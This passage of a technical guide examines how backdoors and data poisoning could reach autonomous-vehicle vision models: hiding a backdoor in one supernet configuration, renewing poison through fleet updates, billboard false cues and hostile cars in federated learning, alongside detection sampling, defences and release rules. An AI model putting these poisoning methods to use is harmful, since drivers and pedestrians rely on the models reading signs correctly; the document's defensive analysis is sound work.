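The tests described so far assume that every car runs the same complete network. If the manufacturer had built the sign model as a supernet, a car would run a large sub-network (a selectable part of the model) in a storm and a smaller one in sunshine. The analyst would then have to decide which sub-networks to test, and test them again after every update.

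### How the configurations share weights

Suppose the storm configuration is the largest in the supernet and the sunshine configuration is the smallest. Cai and colleagues nest small configurations inside large ones. Where the storm configuration uses four layers, the sunshine configuration uses the first two and skips the rest. Within each layer, it uses only the channels (the separate signals that the layer computes) with the largest weights. Its smaller image filters are the centres of the larger ones, with a small correction.

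In one supernet that Oygenblik and colleagues tested, the smallest configuration had 2.16 million weights and the largest had 6.10 million. If a car used the largest configuration in storms and the smallest on sunny days, about a third of the weights it used in storms would also be in use on sunny days.

Sharing weights saves memory and makes switching fast. The method in *TIPS* (2023) keeps the supernet in memory with a 1.9-kilobyte list of configurations, and switches between them by looking up the new layer widths. Loading a separate saved network took 287 milliseconds on average, enough time for a car at 100 kilometres an hour to travel about 8 metres.

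### Whether production cars use supernets

There is no public evidence that any production vehicle uses a supernet. *Subgraph Stationary Hardware-Software Inference Co-Design* (2023) mentions self-driving cars as a possible application because quiet suburbs and dense cities place different demands on the software. Georgia Tech's news item *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* states that supernets "power autonomous driving systems" but names no vehicle. The research it describes used public image collections and no production system.

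Supernets take a lot of manual work to build. *AutoTailor* (2025) aims to automate that work, which may make supernets more attractive to manufacturers. An analyst should ask about supernets even if the manufacturer describes the sign model as a single network.

### A backdoor in one configuration

Oygenblik and colleagues presented their attack, VillainNet, at the ACM CCS security conference in October 2025. They tested two supernets, based on the common image-recognition designs MobileNetV3 and ResNet, on small photographs and German traffic signs. Such a supernet can contain up to 10¹⁹ configurations.

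They first tried ordinary poisoning, training a whole traffic-sign supernet on partly poisoned images. The backdoor appeared in all 1,000 configurations they sampled, so testing any one of them would have revealed it. When they trained only a medium-sized configuration on poisoned images, the backdoor still spread to others through the shared weights. Every configuration that used more than about 150 million calculations per image misread more than half of the marked signs.

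VillainNet confined the backdoor much better. The attacker's chosen configuration gave the attacker's answer on 75.0 to 99.9 per cent of triggered images, depending on the experiment. In 12 further experiments on traffic signs, the backdoor appeared in 4 to 67 of 1,000 sampled configurations, with an average of 33. The experiment with the lowest count targeted the largest configuration. But confinement sometimes failed. In one experiment with photographs, a backdoor meant for another configuration also worked 72.3 per cent of the time in the largest one.

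Oygenblik (2025) reports in *VillainNet Presented at CCS25* that the conference's evaluation committee reproduced the results. The results don't support the news item's claim that the attack can affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI, because a car without a supernet has no other configurations to hide a backdoor in. The attacker also has to tamper with the supernet or its training and know how the car selects a configuration. A compromised supplier could do this, and manufacturers have a reason to use suppliers because training a supernet can take more than a thousand hours on a graphics processor.

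### How many configurations to sample

If a share *p* of configurations shows the backdoor, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a rate of 4 in 1,000, an analyst who tests configurations one by one needs 250 tests on average to find the first. But a fixed sample of 250 has only a 63 per cent chance of including one, because 0.996²⁵⁰ is about 0.37. For a 95 per cent chance, the analyst needs 748 tests.

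| Configurations that show the backdoor | Average search | Chance that 250 samples include one | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 in 1,000 | 15 | over 99.9% | 44 |
| 33 in 1,000 | 30 | over 99.9% | 90 |
| 4 in 1,000 | 250 | 63% | 748 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 22% | 2,995 |

The last row matters because four hits in a single sample give only a rough estimate. The true rate in that experiment could plausibly be between about 1 and 10 in 1,000.

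Oygenblik and colleagues report that a defender needs 66 samples on average. This figure is the mean of the averages from the 12 experiments, and a few experiments with long searches raise it. In half of the experiments, the average was 30 samples or fewer. An analyst who planned for 66 samples would have a good chance of finding most of these backdoors but only a 23 per cent chance of finding the most concentrated one.

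Even these calculations make detection look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers counted a configuration as detectable if its attack success rate, measured with the attacker's own trigger, was more than two standard deviations above the average for a clean supernet. In the most concentrated case, that cutoff is roughly 4 per cent, and no sampled configuration misread more than 11.1 per cent of marked signs. The chosen configuration misread 99.4 per cent, so it was evidently not in the sample. An analyst who doesn't know the trigger would have to run a scanner on each configuration, and a scanner designed for backdoors that work almost every time would probably miss one that works 11 per cent of the time.

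If a scanner caught only half of the affected configurations, the 95 per cent figure would rise from 748 to 1,497. False alarms are also a problem because, if the success rates in a clean supernet followed a bell curve, about 23 configurations in 1,000 would exceed the two-standard-deviation cutoff by chance. The researchers do not report the actual number for a clean supernet.

In an appendix omitted from the conference version of the paper, Oygenblik and colleagues report variants of the attack that showed in none of 100 sampled configurations. Those variants may be harder to find than the 4-in-1,000 case, but the sample is too small to tell, because a sample of 100 would miss a backdoor with that rate 67 per cent of the time.

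Testing takes little computing time when the analyst knows the trigger. Cai and colleagues measured the accuracy of 16,000 configurations on 10,000 images each in about 40 hours on a graphics processor, or about nine seconds per configuration. At that speed, 748 tests would take less than two hours. Scanning each configuration for an unknown trigger would take far longer.

### Testing the configurations the car selects

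Random sampling makes sense only if the analyst can't find out which configurations the car uses. An attacker who wants the car to misread signs in a storm must put the backdoor in a configuration that the car selects in storms. If the car's software chooses among 20 configurations and one has the backdoor, testing ten at random gives a 50 per cent chance of including it, and testing all 20 is certain to include it. A random sample of 748 from the 10¹⁹ possible configurations would almost never include the one with the backdoor, and could only reveal weaker traces of it in similar configurations.

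Testing the configurations in use also means testing the one where the backdoor is strongest and a scanner is most likely to find it.

A manufacturer loses little by keeping the list of configurations short. *CompOFA* (Sahni, Varshini and colleagues, 2021) notes that many of the 10¹⁹ configurations are inferior to others, and that differences in speed between configurations are often too small to measure. It increases the number of layers and the width together, which leaves three settings for each of five units, or 3⁵ = 243 configurations. The resulting supernet offered an equally good trade-off between accuracy and speed, and training it took 493 processor hours instead of 978. At nine seconds per configuration, an analyst could test all 243 for a known trigger in under 40 minutes.

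The analyst should take the list of configurations from both the software that selects them and the driving logs, since logs from June might never show the storm configuration. The car should also refuse any configuration that isn't on the list. Otherwise, a small change to the selection rule could activate one that nobody has tested, even if the weights stayed the same. The analyst should therefore record the selection rule along with the versions of the map and settings.

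Each test should use the model in the form the car runs. *Mind Your Heart* (2022) describes a backdoor designed to evade tests on an ordinary model and to work after the buyer converts the model into one that can stop early and answer from an intermediate layer. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) show that compressing a model can activate a hidden backdoor that does not affect the uncompressed model's accuracy, and they calculate the minimum compression such an attack needs. A supplier's test of the original supernet would therefore not be enough if the manufacturer later compressed it to fit the car's computer.

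### How updates affect a rarely used configuration

If the January update trains only the sunshine configuration, it also changes the weights that the sunshine and storm configurations share. The weights used only in storms keep their June values. In the next storm, the car would combine old and new weights that nobody has trained together.

Changes to the shared weights could disable a backdoor and later restore it. Suppose the storm configuration's response to the sticker is *a* + *b*, where *a* comes from the shared weights and *b* from the storm-only weights, and the backdoor works when the total exceeds 1. In June, *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.5, so the total is 1.2. If the January update lowers *a* to 0.4, the total falls to 0.9 and the backdoor stops working, although nobody trained the storm configuration. Because *b* is still 0.5, a March update that raises *a* to 0.6 would bring the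 total to 1.1, and the backdoor would work again.

Ordinary sign recognition can break in the same way. In *Overcoming Multi-Model Forgetting*, Benyahia, Yu and colleagues (2019) trained two networks that shared some layers, one after the other, to read handwritten digits. Training the second network made the first less accurate, and more so when they shared more layers. Both networks learned from the same digits, so the overwritten weights caused the drop, not a change in the data. A manufacturer that updated only the sunshine configuration could therefore damage the storm configuration even if the weather in its images hadn't changed.

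Similar damage can occur while engineers first train a supernet. *DεpS* (2024) reports that the full network can lose accuracy when training starts to include smaller configurations, because the shared weights change rapidly. It addresses this by including the full network in every training step and starting the smaller ones at lower learning rates. Benyahia and colleagues instead penalised changes to shared weights that mattered to the first network. This reduced forgetting by 99 per cent if the first network had finished training and by 52 per cent if it had stopped early. The penalty resembles EWC, so it might also preserve a backdoor that depends on those weights.

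Engineers could also train a random selection of configurations at each step, as Sahni and colleagues did with four at a time. If each of the 243 configurations is equally likely to be selected, any particular one is trained in only about 1.6 per cent of the steps, but its weights change far more often because other configurations share them. Even a weight used only in a unit's largest setting belongs to a third of all configurations, so the chance that at least one of the four uses it is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80 per cent. A backdoor in a rarely trained configuration may therefore depend on an unusual combination of weights, even though training often changes each of those weights.

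Storm-only weights are more isolated if the engineers train only the sunshine configuration. The closest comparison is with mixture-of-experts language models, which send each piece of text to a few of many specialised parts, called experts. According to *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026), an expert receives updates in proportion to how often the model selects it. *BadMoE* (2025) suggests that clean data interferes less with a backdoor in rarely used experts. But each expert has its own weights, so this comparison is little help in analysing the weights that a supernet's configurations share.

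### Measuring persistence in a supernet

No one appears to have published a test of whether a backdoor in one configuration survives later updates. Oygenblik and colleagues measured their backdoors after planting them, but not after further clean training. The final appendix of the full paper covers only how one training setting affects the attack's concealment and whether the training succeeds.

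Engineers could settle the question for the sign model by putting a harmless test backdoor in its storm configuration. They would copy this supernet and a matching one without the backdoor, then give all the copies the same series of winter updates but train different configurations in each copy.

| Configurations trained in each update | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Sunshine only | Whether changes to the shared weights are enough to remove the backdoor or damage sign recognition in storms |
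| Storm only | Whether clean training of the affected configuration removes the backdoor |
| Both | How the backdoor fares if the manufacturer updates every configuration that the car uses |
| A random selection | Whether training many other configurations removes it |

After each update, the engineers would measure accuracy and the attack success rate in every configuration that the car can select. They would also test a fixed random sample of the others, in case the backdoor spreads to them. To see how much sharing weights matters, they would train a copy of the storm configuration as a separate network on the same images. As with the other tests, they should use several seeds and datasets.

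Suppose the backdoor survived ten updates when the engineers trained only the sunshine configuration, but just two when they trained both. The manufacturer would have a good reason to include the storm configuration in every update, even in summer.

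## Examining fleet data as a route for poisoning

A backdoor planted in one round of poisoning fades only if the later training data is clean. A fleet gathers new images for every update, so someone who can place altered signs where the cars drive may get images of them into January's training data and again into February's. In each update, the clean images would weaken the backdoor while the altered signs renewed it.

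### Why repeated poisoning lasts

A simple model shows the effect. Let *s* be the strength of the backdoor, *f* the share of it that survives an update, and *a* the amount that new poison adds:

*s*ₙₑₓₜ = *f* *s* + *a*

With *f* at 0.7 and no new poison, a strength of 100 falls to 70, 49 and 34 over three updates. If new poison adds *a* = 20 at each update, the strength falls to 90, 83 and 78, and eventually settles at *a*/(1 − *f*), or about 67. Faster forgetting lowers that level but cannot bring it to zero. The real situation may be worse, because a model that once had a backdoor can relearn it faster than a clean model learns it.

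Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured the difference in *Can Backdoor Attacks Survive Time-Varying Models?*, the first version of the survivability study. They poisoned 5 per cent of the small photographs in one update, then ran 14 more updates, either clean or with a little more poison in each. The table shows how many of these later updates the backdoor survived on average. The last column is for the learning rate that rises and then falls during each update.

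| Poison in each later update | Success rate above 50% | Success rate above 75% | Above 50%, rising and falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 8.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.02% | 13.8 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| 0.05% | 14 | 12.0 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 14 | 14 | 14 |

A share of 0.05 per cent is a hundredth of the original dose, or about 12 images if each update used all 25,000 photographs set aside for updates. The rising and falling learning rate, which removed one-time backdoors in a single update, didn't help at that level, although it worked well at 0.01 per cent. It also worked once the poisoning stopped. In the appendix to the revised version, Li and colleagues report zero survivability under this schedule even after the attacker had poisoned two or five updates.

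These tiny shares maintained a backdoor that a much larger dose had created, and they may not be enough to create one. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a 2024 study of models that predict a car's path, found that a small portion of poisoned data did not teach the model the trigger at all. Maintaining a backdoor also gives the company repeated chances to notice the attack, because Li and colleagues' attacker had to poison every update to keep the success rate reliably above 75 per cent.

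Poisoning the data once can have the same effect as poisoning it repeatedly if the company keeps the images. When Li and colleagues retrained a model from scratch on all its old and new data, the backdoor's success rate stayed at 100 per cent because the poisoned images were still in the collection. A company that switches from fine-tuning to full retraining therefore loses the benefit of forgetting unless it also removes the poisoned images from its archive.

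### Backdoors in incremental learners

Incremental learning is another name for continual learning. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested 11 methods, mostly on ten tasks made by rearranging the pixels of handwritten digits. Their attacker wanted any wrong answer on triggered images, so they measured accuracy on those images.

With EWC, which penalises changes to important weights, poisoning just 0.1 per cent of the first task's images cut average accuracy on triggered digits across all ten tasks to 14.48 per cent, about 80 points lower than without the attack. Poison affected later tasks more than earlier ones. Under one method that replays generated images, poisoning the first task brought accuracy on triggered images in later tasks close to zero, while poisoning the last task lowered it on earlier tasks by only about 30 per cent. The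 method's image generator had learned to draw the trigger, even on digits from a task the attacker had not poisoned. A manufacturer that replays generated road scenes should therefore inspect them too.

Spreading the poison over several tasks made it harder to detect, and poisoning 1 per cent of three tasks did at least as much damage as poisoning 5 per cent of one. Repeated updates also help the attacker. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 30 per cent chance of getting poison into any one update has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten updates. They may not be independent, because a check that stops an attack once may well stop it again.

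The attacks were weaker on small photographs. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the learners, which performed poorly on those images, forgot the backdoor along with everything else. If so, better continual learning could make repeated poisoning more effective.

### A false cue beside the traffic lights

An attacker may be able to poison a model by changing only the surroundings, without altering a sign or a label. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) used this method to teach a traffic-light classifier a false cue in CARLA, a driving simulator. The classifier was 99.57 per cent accurate in the town where it was trained, which had 24 traffic lights, but only 65.51 per cent accurate in a second town with 37. Retraining on clean data from the second town raised its accuracy there to 98.25 per cent.

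The attacker in the experiment put electronic billboards beside some of the second town's traffic lights. While the car collected training data, each billboard showed a dog at green, a cat at red and a fish at yellow. An honest labeller recorded the true colour of every light. After retraining, the billboards matched the same pictures with different colours, showing a cat at green, for example.

| Lights with billboards during training | Accuracy at those lights | Accuracy at all lights | Accuracy at all lights, billboards moved a few metres |
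|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 | 34% | 34% | 35% |

Moving the billboards made little difference, and the model also followed the false cue at lights that had no billboard during training. Even with all 37 lights affected, the model still relied partly on the lights, since a model that relied only on the pictures would have been wrong every time. Freezing most of the network helped a little. With billboards at 18 lights, accuracy at those lights was 74 per cent when Patel and colleagues retrained only the last fifth of the parameters and 62 per cent when they retrained all of them.

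The paper calls this online learning, but the researchers collected a labelled dataset and then retrained the model on it. A company that retrains centrally could face the same problem.

Later studies have widened the range of cues. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) describes poison that still works when the target object appears from another viewpoint, against another background or in different light. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger was the way surrounding vehicles moved. The attack required poisoning a large share of the training data, between 10 and 40 per cent, and harmless movements similar to the trigger also misled the driving model unless the researchers trained it to ignore them. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) applies correctly labelled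 poison to models that copy an expert's actions, and gives a car that accelerates at a red light as an example of the danger.

In all three studies, the attacker altered the training data directly, so the studies do not show that an outsider could achieve the same effect by changing a real street. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) found no known incidents of poisoning attacks on autonomous vehicles.

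### Hostile cars in federated learning

In federated learning, the company never sees the labels on the cars' images. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) simulated 100 cars, 30 of them hostile, learning to classify road surfaces from real camera images. In each of 60 rounds, the server picked 20 cars at random. The hostile cars labelled hazards as something safer: water as a dry road, gravel as asphalt, and severely uneven surfaces as smooth.

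Without a defence, the share of hazardous images that the shared model recognised fell by an average of 43 percentage points across six network designs and three tasks. Overall accuracy fell by only 10 points, so a company that watched just that figure would have underestimated the damage. The attack used no trigger, so the error would affect every car on every such road.

A hostile share of 30 per cent is high. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, the attacker would need to control 30,000, although a flaw in the software that all the cars run might make that possible. *BackFed* (2025), a set of standard tests for backdoors in federated learning, assumes 10 per cent. In one of Liu and Papadimitratos's networks, the undefended model classified water as "dry" in 8 per cent of cases when no cars were hostile and in 47 per cent when 40 per cent were.

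Their defence kept that figure below 6 per cent. It checks for suspicious changes in the weights that feed the two most affected outputs, excludes cars that it flags repeatedly, and then subtracts the excluded cars' earlier contributions from the model. For another network, flagging alone brought recognition of water to 61 per cent, adding exclusion raised it to 75, and adding subtraction raised it to 88, compared with 72 per cent without any attack. The subtraction may therefore have overcorrected, making the model more likely to report water than honest training would have. That error is safer than the attacker's, but an analyst should still test for it.

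### Selecting scenes

A company can begin by controlling which recorded scenes enter the training data. Signed recordings help catch images that someone altered in transit from the camera, which *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists as one way to poison a vision system. Signatures do not help against a real billboard or sticker, because the camera's recording of it is unaltered.

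Automatic selection can even favour the attacker. Companies look for unusual scenes because the model can learn most from them. Suppose the software keeps 1 per cent of ordinary scenes and 50 per cent of unusual ones, including those with altered signs. If scenes with altered signs make up 0.01 per cent of what the cars record, they will make up about 0.5 per cent of the training data. That is ten times the share at which Li and colleagues' backdoor persisted through all 14 updates.

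The opposite policy, discarding anything unusual, would remove many altered signs but also much of the data the company needs. A filter fitted to images from June would treat the first snowfall as an anomaly, and an overturned lorry or a sign half torn off by a storm as an even greater one. The company should instead hold such scenes for a person to inspect, and compare snowy scenes with other snowy scenes.

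### Checking labels

A second labeller would probably notice a picture of a flooded road marked "dry". However, random checks need to be large. If 0.05 per cent of the labels are false, a sample must contain about 6,000 images to have a 95 per cent chance of including a false one. In federated learning, nobody outside the car can make this check unless the car releases some images.

Training data can teach a model false cues even when every label is correct, as in *Bait and Switch*. Engineers can look for such cues by covering or swapping the surroundings of a traffic light and checking whether the model's answer changes. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) treats backdoors as a form of spurious correlation, a link that holds in the training data but not in the world. It describes a defence that trains one model to pick up the false cue, then trains another to ignore it. The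 second model may also learn to ignore useful context, such as the stop line painted in front of a stop sign.

Another approach is to look for groups within a class. Zhong and colleagues sorted the network's internal signals for each predicted digit into two clusters. The cluster their method flagged contained 2,896 of the 3,000 poisoned images (96.5 per cent) and 125 clean ones. But poisoned images made up 5 per cent of the data, and the method used the expected amount of poison to recognise the suspicious cluster. A dozen poisoned images might not form a visible cluster, and several hundred genuine images of snow-covered stop signs probably would.

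Labellers also disagree most often about difficult scenes. If the company drops every disputed image, it will lose images of signs that snow or glare makes hard to read. Asking a third labeller costs more but keeps those images.

### Comparing sensors

Data from one of the car's sensors can be used to check data from another. A life-sized picture of a pedestrian on the back of a bus may look like a person in the camera's video, while lidar measures a flat surface. Comparing the two recordings can also expose an object that someone has edited into the video but not into the lidar data.

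Comparing camera and lidar data fails when the misleading object is real. Every sensor would correctly register one of Patel and colleagues' billboards as a billboard. Lidar also can't confirm the colour of a traffic light. The lidar data may be poisoned too. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (2026) considers an attacker who slightly alters lidar examples in public datasets without changing their labels. If the company trains its lidar model on that data, agreement between camera and lidar becomes weaker evidence.

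Sensors that nobody has tampered with also disagree, especially in heavy snow or spray. A map can also contradict a genuine sign that road workers put up an hour earlier. Dropping every scene with a disagreement would therefore remove much of the bad-weather data and most temporary signs, so disagreement is better used as a reason to inspect a scene.

### Limiting any one place or vehicle

A cap on the images from one junction or car stops a single source from flooding an update, but it does much less against a patient attacker. If an update contains 100,000 images and the company accepts at most 20 from any junction, an attacker can reach 0.05 per cent with 50 images from three junctions. The three affected lights in *Bait and Switch* would also have passed a cap that gave every light an equal share.

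A cap per vehicle works only if the company knows that each vehicle is real. *CARVY-FL* (2026) points out that an attacker can add fake participants as well as take over genuine ones. In Liu and Papadimitratos's work, cars carry digital certificates for this reason, but a genuine car with a valid certificate can still be hostile.

Caps should therefore also apply to the combined total across several updates. An attacker who must renew a backdoor every month may have to reuse the same cars or junctions, and a record of where each image came from could reveal the pattern.

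Some real hazards exist in only one place, such as an unusual tram signal or a mountain road where rocks fall. If the only junction with that signal produces 200 useful images, a cap of 20 discards 180 of them. The company could admit more after inspecting the site, or keep the surplus as test images, which cannot poison the model.

### Combining the cars' updates

The last check comes when the server combines the cars' changes. If it weights each change by the number of images each car reports using, a car that reports 10,000 gets just over half the total weight when 99 other cars report 100 each. Liu and Papadimitratos give every accepted car the same weight to prevent this.

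Other rules look for changes that differ from the rest. One of them, Krum, keeps only the change that lies closest to the others. This can stop an attacker who sends an enormous change to overwrite the shared model. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) states the condition for *m* hostile cars among *n* participants:

2*m* + 2 < *n*

With 20 participants, Krum can tolerate at most eight hostile ones. Such limits apply to each round, not to the whole fleet. If 30 of 100 cars are hostile and the server picks 20 at random each round, it will pick nine or more hostile cars about 9 per cent of the time, or in roughly five rounds out of 60.

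Krum also did badly because honest cars' data differ. In one of Liu and Papadimitratos's tests, the model recognised only 5 per cent of water images with Krum, compared with 38 per cent with plain averaging. These differences helped the attacker even without Krum. As the data became more uneven from car to car, the undefended model's rate of calling water "dry" rose from 19 to 33 per cent.

Hostile cars can also cooperate. *Poster* (2026), a short paper on cars that jointly train a model to predict the road ahead, considers attackers who split one harmful change into several that each look normal. Combined, the changes would leave the car's prediction of the next moment accurate but distort the longer-range predictions it uses to plan. The server should therefore test long predictions as well as short ones. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) adds that no such rule can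 guarantee protection once the share of hostile cars exceeds the rule's limit, and recommends separately monitoring how accuracy changes across the fleet. When vehicles exchange updates directly, the server cannot intervene. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) found that false labels spread from vehicle to vehicle over several steps in this setting, although its models detected network attacks rather than driving cars.

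Cars in unusual places are most at risk of wrongful rejection. If only a few cars drive through a snowy valley, their changes will differ from the majority's, and Krum will rarely choose one. Liu and Papadimitratos's defence treats the more tightly grouped set of changes as hostile, so it might flag honest cars in the same valley, which may send similar changes. It gives each car a starting rating of 0.80 and lowers it by 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 for consecutive flags, so three in a row exclude the car. The server would then subtract what the model had learned about snow from that car. Comparing cars with others in similar conditions would reduce this risk, provided the group isn't so small that a few hostile cars form its majority.

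A manufacturer can measure both kinds of error by running harmless test poison through its real checks, together with rare scenes that people have confirmed as genuine. One copy of the model would receive the poison once, and another a little in every update. The engineers would count how many poisoned images and how many genuine scenes each check rejects. After the poison stops, they should keep training both copies and measure how well the backdoor survives in each, much as *BackFed* continues training for 300 rounds after its attacks end.

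## Deciding when an updated model needs a new analysis

After each round of training, the manufacturer has to decide whether to send the new version of the sign model to the cars. A full security analysis, with new sticker searches, backdoor scans, repeated training and survivability tests, could easily take longer than the month between updates. A practical policy is to run a short set of tests on every release and repeat the full analysis only when something important has changed. How well this works depends partly on which weights each update starts from.

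### Four ways to produce the next version

The company can freeze the June weights, fine-tune the latest release each month, fine-tune the same audited checkpoint each month on all the images collected since, or retrain from scratch on all the data.

Suppose the June model was trained on 100,000 images, each month adds 10,000, and every method makes the same number of passes over its images. Over twelve monthly updates, one pass per update totals 120,000 images for fine-tuning the previous release, 780,000 for fine-tuning from the June checkpoint, and 1.98 million for retraining from scratch.

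| Method | Training cost | Forgetting | Traceability | Effect on a hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the weights | None | None, but the model learns nothing about new conditions | One version to document | Leaves it intact |
| Fine-tune the last release | Lowest of the three training methods | Can build up over many updates | An auditor needs the records of every update | May weaken it each time, but carries any new backdoor forward |
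| Fine-tune from one audited checkpoint | Rises as images accumulate | Comes from a single round of training | An auditor needs the checkpoint and one round's records | Starts each time with whatever the checkpoint contains |
| Retrain from scratch | Highest | Little, if the old images stay in the training data | Depends on a complete archive | Discards one that exists only in the old weights, but relearns one from poisoned images |

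Freezing the model's weights keeps the auditor's tests with adversarial stickers valid, but it also gives anyone with a copy of the weights unlimited time to search for new stickers that fool the model.

The two kinds of fine-tuning differ most in how much of an old backdoor they leave in the model. If each update left 70 per cent of the backdoor's strength, about 12 per cent would remain after six successive updates. If each of the six updates started from the June checkpoint instead, every resulting model would keep about 70 per cent, or somewhat less as the training set grew. Starting from June is better when a backdoor arrives in February's images, because the company can remove those images and train again. A company that fine-tunes the last release would also have to discard every version since February.

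Even retraining from scratch can bring a backdoor back if the company reuses a supplier's pretrained component.

For the sign model, the best compromise is probably to fine-tune it each month from an audited checkpoint and retrain it from scratch each year on checked images. The yearly version would get a full analysis and become the next checkpoint.

### What to test at every release

Some tests are cheap enough to repeat for every version, including one that differs only in its stored batch normalisation averages:

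- accuracy for each class of sign in each driving condition, including conditions missing from the latest images
- data drift, the relative distance of each layer, and disagreement on fixed scenes
- the attack success rate for every known trigger, in every configuration the car can select and in the compressed form that the car runs
- stickers that fooled earlier versions, because an attacker may still have the old weights
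- a short new search for misleading stickers
- a comparison of the weights' digital fingerprint with the training records

The analyst should compare each version with both the previous release and the last fully analysed version. If ten successive updates each change the answers on 1.5 per cent of the test scenes, no single update looks large, but the tenth version could differ from the original on up to 15 per cent of the scenes.

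Sound models will sometimes fail a check by chance. If each release faces ten independent checks and a sound model has a 1 per cent chance of failing each one, the probability of at least one false alarm in twelve monthly releases is about 70 per cent. Engineers, who will be tempted to rerun a failed check until it passes, should decide in advance how many new scenes a repeat test will use and count the results of both tests. Someone outside the training team should also keep some of the marked signs secret, so that nobody tunes the model to pass.

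### What triggers a full new analysis

Four kinds of change should trigger a full analysis even if the routine tests look good:

- **A new data source.** A new country, camera, labelling contractor or image supplier gives outsiders another way to get poisoned examples into the training data.
- **Drift beyond a set limit.** The company can set the limit from ordinary past months and from the disagreement between repeated training runs. It must do so before it sees the new version's results.
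- **A changed learning method.** A new learning-rate schedule, replay store or penalty on weight changes can alter how long a backdoor survives.
- **An unexplained change in behaviour.** This includes improvements, since a model may have learned a false cue that happens to work on the test images.

Manufacturers have reason to resist a long list of changes that would require a new analysis. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, warned the American road-safety regulator that extensive documentation can freeze specifications and slow the updates that improve a system. It also asked the regulator not to require full recertification for small adjustments to the conditions in which a car may drive. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists an October 2026 proposal from the Netherlands that goes further. Authorities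 would regulate a company's procedures for data, testing and change control, so that model updates would not need re-approval.

Good procedures would catch many mistakes, but a company can follow them perfectly and still train on a poisoned image that nobody noticed. Only a test of the resulting model can show whether it responds to a known sticker. If the conditions that require a new analysis are set in advance, most monthly updates would need only the routine tests, which partly answers the industry's objection.

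The routine tests would have to be broader for an end-to-end system, in which one model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. Training such a model on new pictures of snowy signs could change how it steers, so testing only its sign recognition would not be enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan has asked UN experts to consider specific requirements for these systems because their decisions are hard to inspect and their behaviour can be hard to reproduce.

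### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

A staged release sends the new version to a few cars before the rest, but a trial with too few cars can miss a rare fault. If a fault appears once in 10,000 days of driving by one car, 100 cars have a 7 per cent chance of revealing it in a week, while 5,000 cars have a 97 per cent chance. The trial cars should also drive in the conditions that the update concerns. A staged release is a poor test for a backdoor, however, since the attacker can keep the trigger off the roads until every car has the update.

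Monitoring can use near misses as well as crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises European Commission research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A measure based on the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Such measures could reveal that an update has made cars drive less safely, but engineers would still have to find the cause.

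If monitoring finds a serious problem, the company can roll back to an earlier version. Along with that version's weights, it must restore the stored averages, settings and maps that match them, or the cars may run a combination nobody has tested.

A rollback can restore an old backdoor. Suppose a yellow sticker fooled the June model 90 per cent of the time and the January update cut that to 3 per cent. If the company went back to the June model because the update had a braking fault, the sticker would again work 90 per cent of the time. The rollback would also help anyone who still has stickers designed for the June weights. Analysts should therefore test every possible rollback version against each newly discovered trigger, and the cars should reject any version the company has revoked, even one with a valid signature.

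Sometimes no earlier version is safe. The June model may have no backdoors but still read snowy signs badly. The company then needs another option, such as keeping the cars off snowy roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed adding to the UN rules on automated driving an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures and a clear route from monitoring results to a review of the vehicle's approval.

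### What the rules require

Several laws and standards cover parts of this process. The two ISO documents are voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes them binding.

| Text | Main requirement | Learning in the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | A certified cybersecurity management system, with up-to-date risk assessments, monitoring for attacks and reports at least once a year | No specific rule |
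| UN Regulation 156 | A certified software-update management system, with records of each version and checks on whether an update affects an approved system | No specific rule |
| UN Regulation 185, on automated driving | A safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service | No specific rule in the published summaries discussed below |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Threat analysis, monitoring and handling of vulnerabilities throughout a vehicle's life | No specific rule, so the company's threat analysis would have to cover it |
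| ISO/PAS 8800 | Evidence that AI components are safe, covering their data, testing and operation | No permission by itself, so the company would have to justify the safety of versions the car creates |
| EU AI Act | Control of feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning | A direct provision, but one that does not apply directly to vehicles |

Regulation 155 lists compromised update procedures among the threats a manufacturer must consider, but it has no separate test for poisoned training data. The manufacturer would have to include poisoning in its own risk assessment.

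Regulation 156 applies more directly to a monthly release. According to the copy of the regulation on Glama, an application for approval must include a certificate for the company's update system. The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, so new weights sent to the cars should count as an update. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. That provision doesn't require the manufacturer to check the previous version for a backdoor.

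The regulation describes an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version. A car that adjusts its own weights receives no package, so it is unclear whether each adjustment would count as an update. A manufacturer should settle this with the approval authority before enabling such learning.

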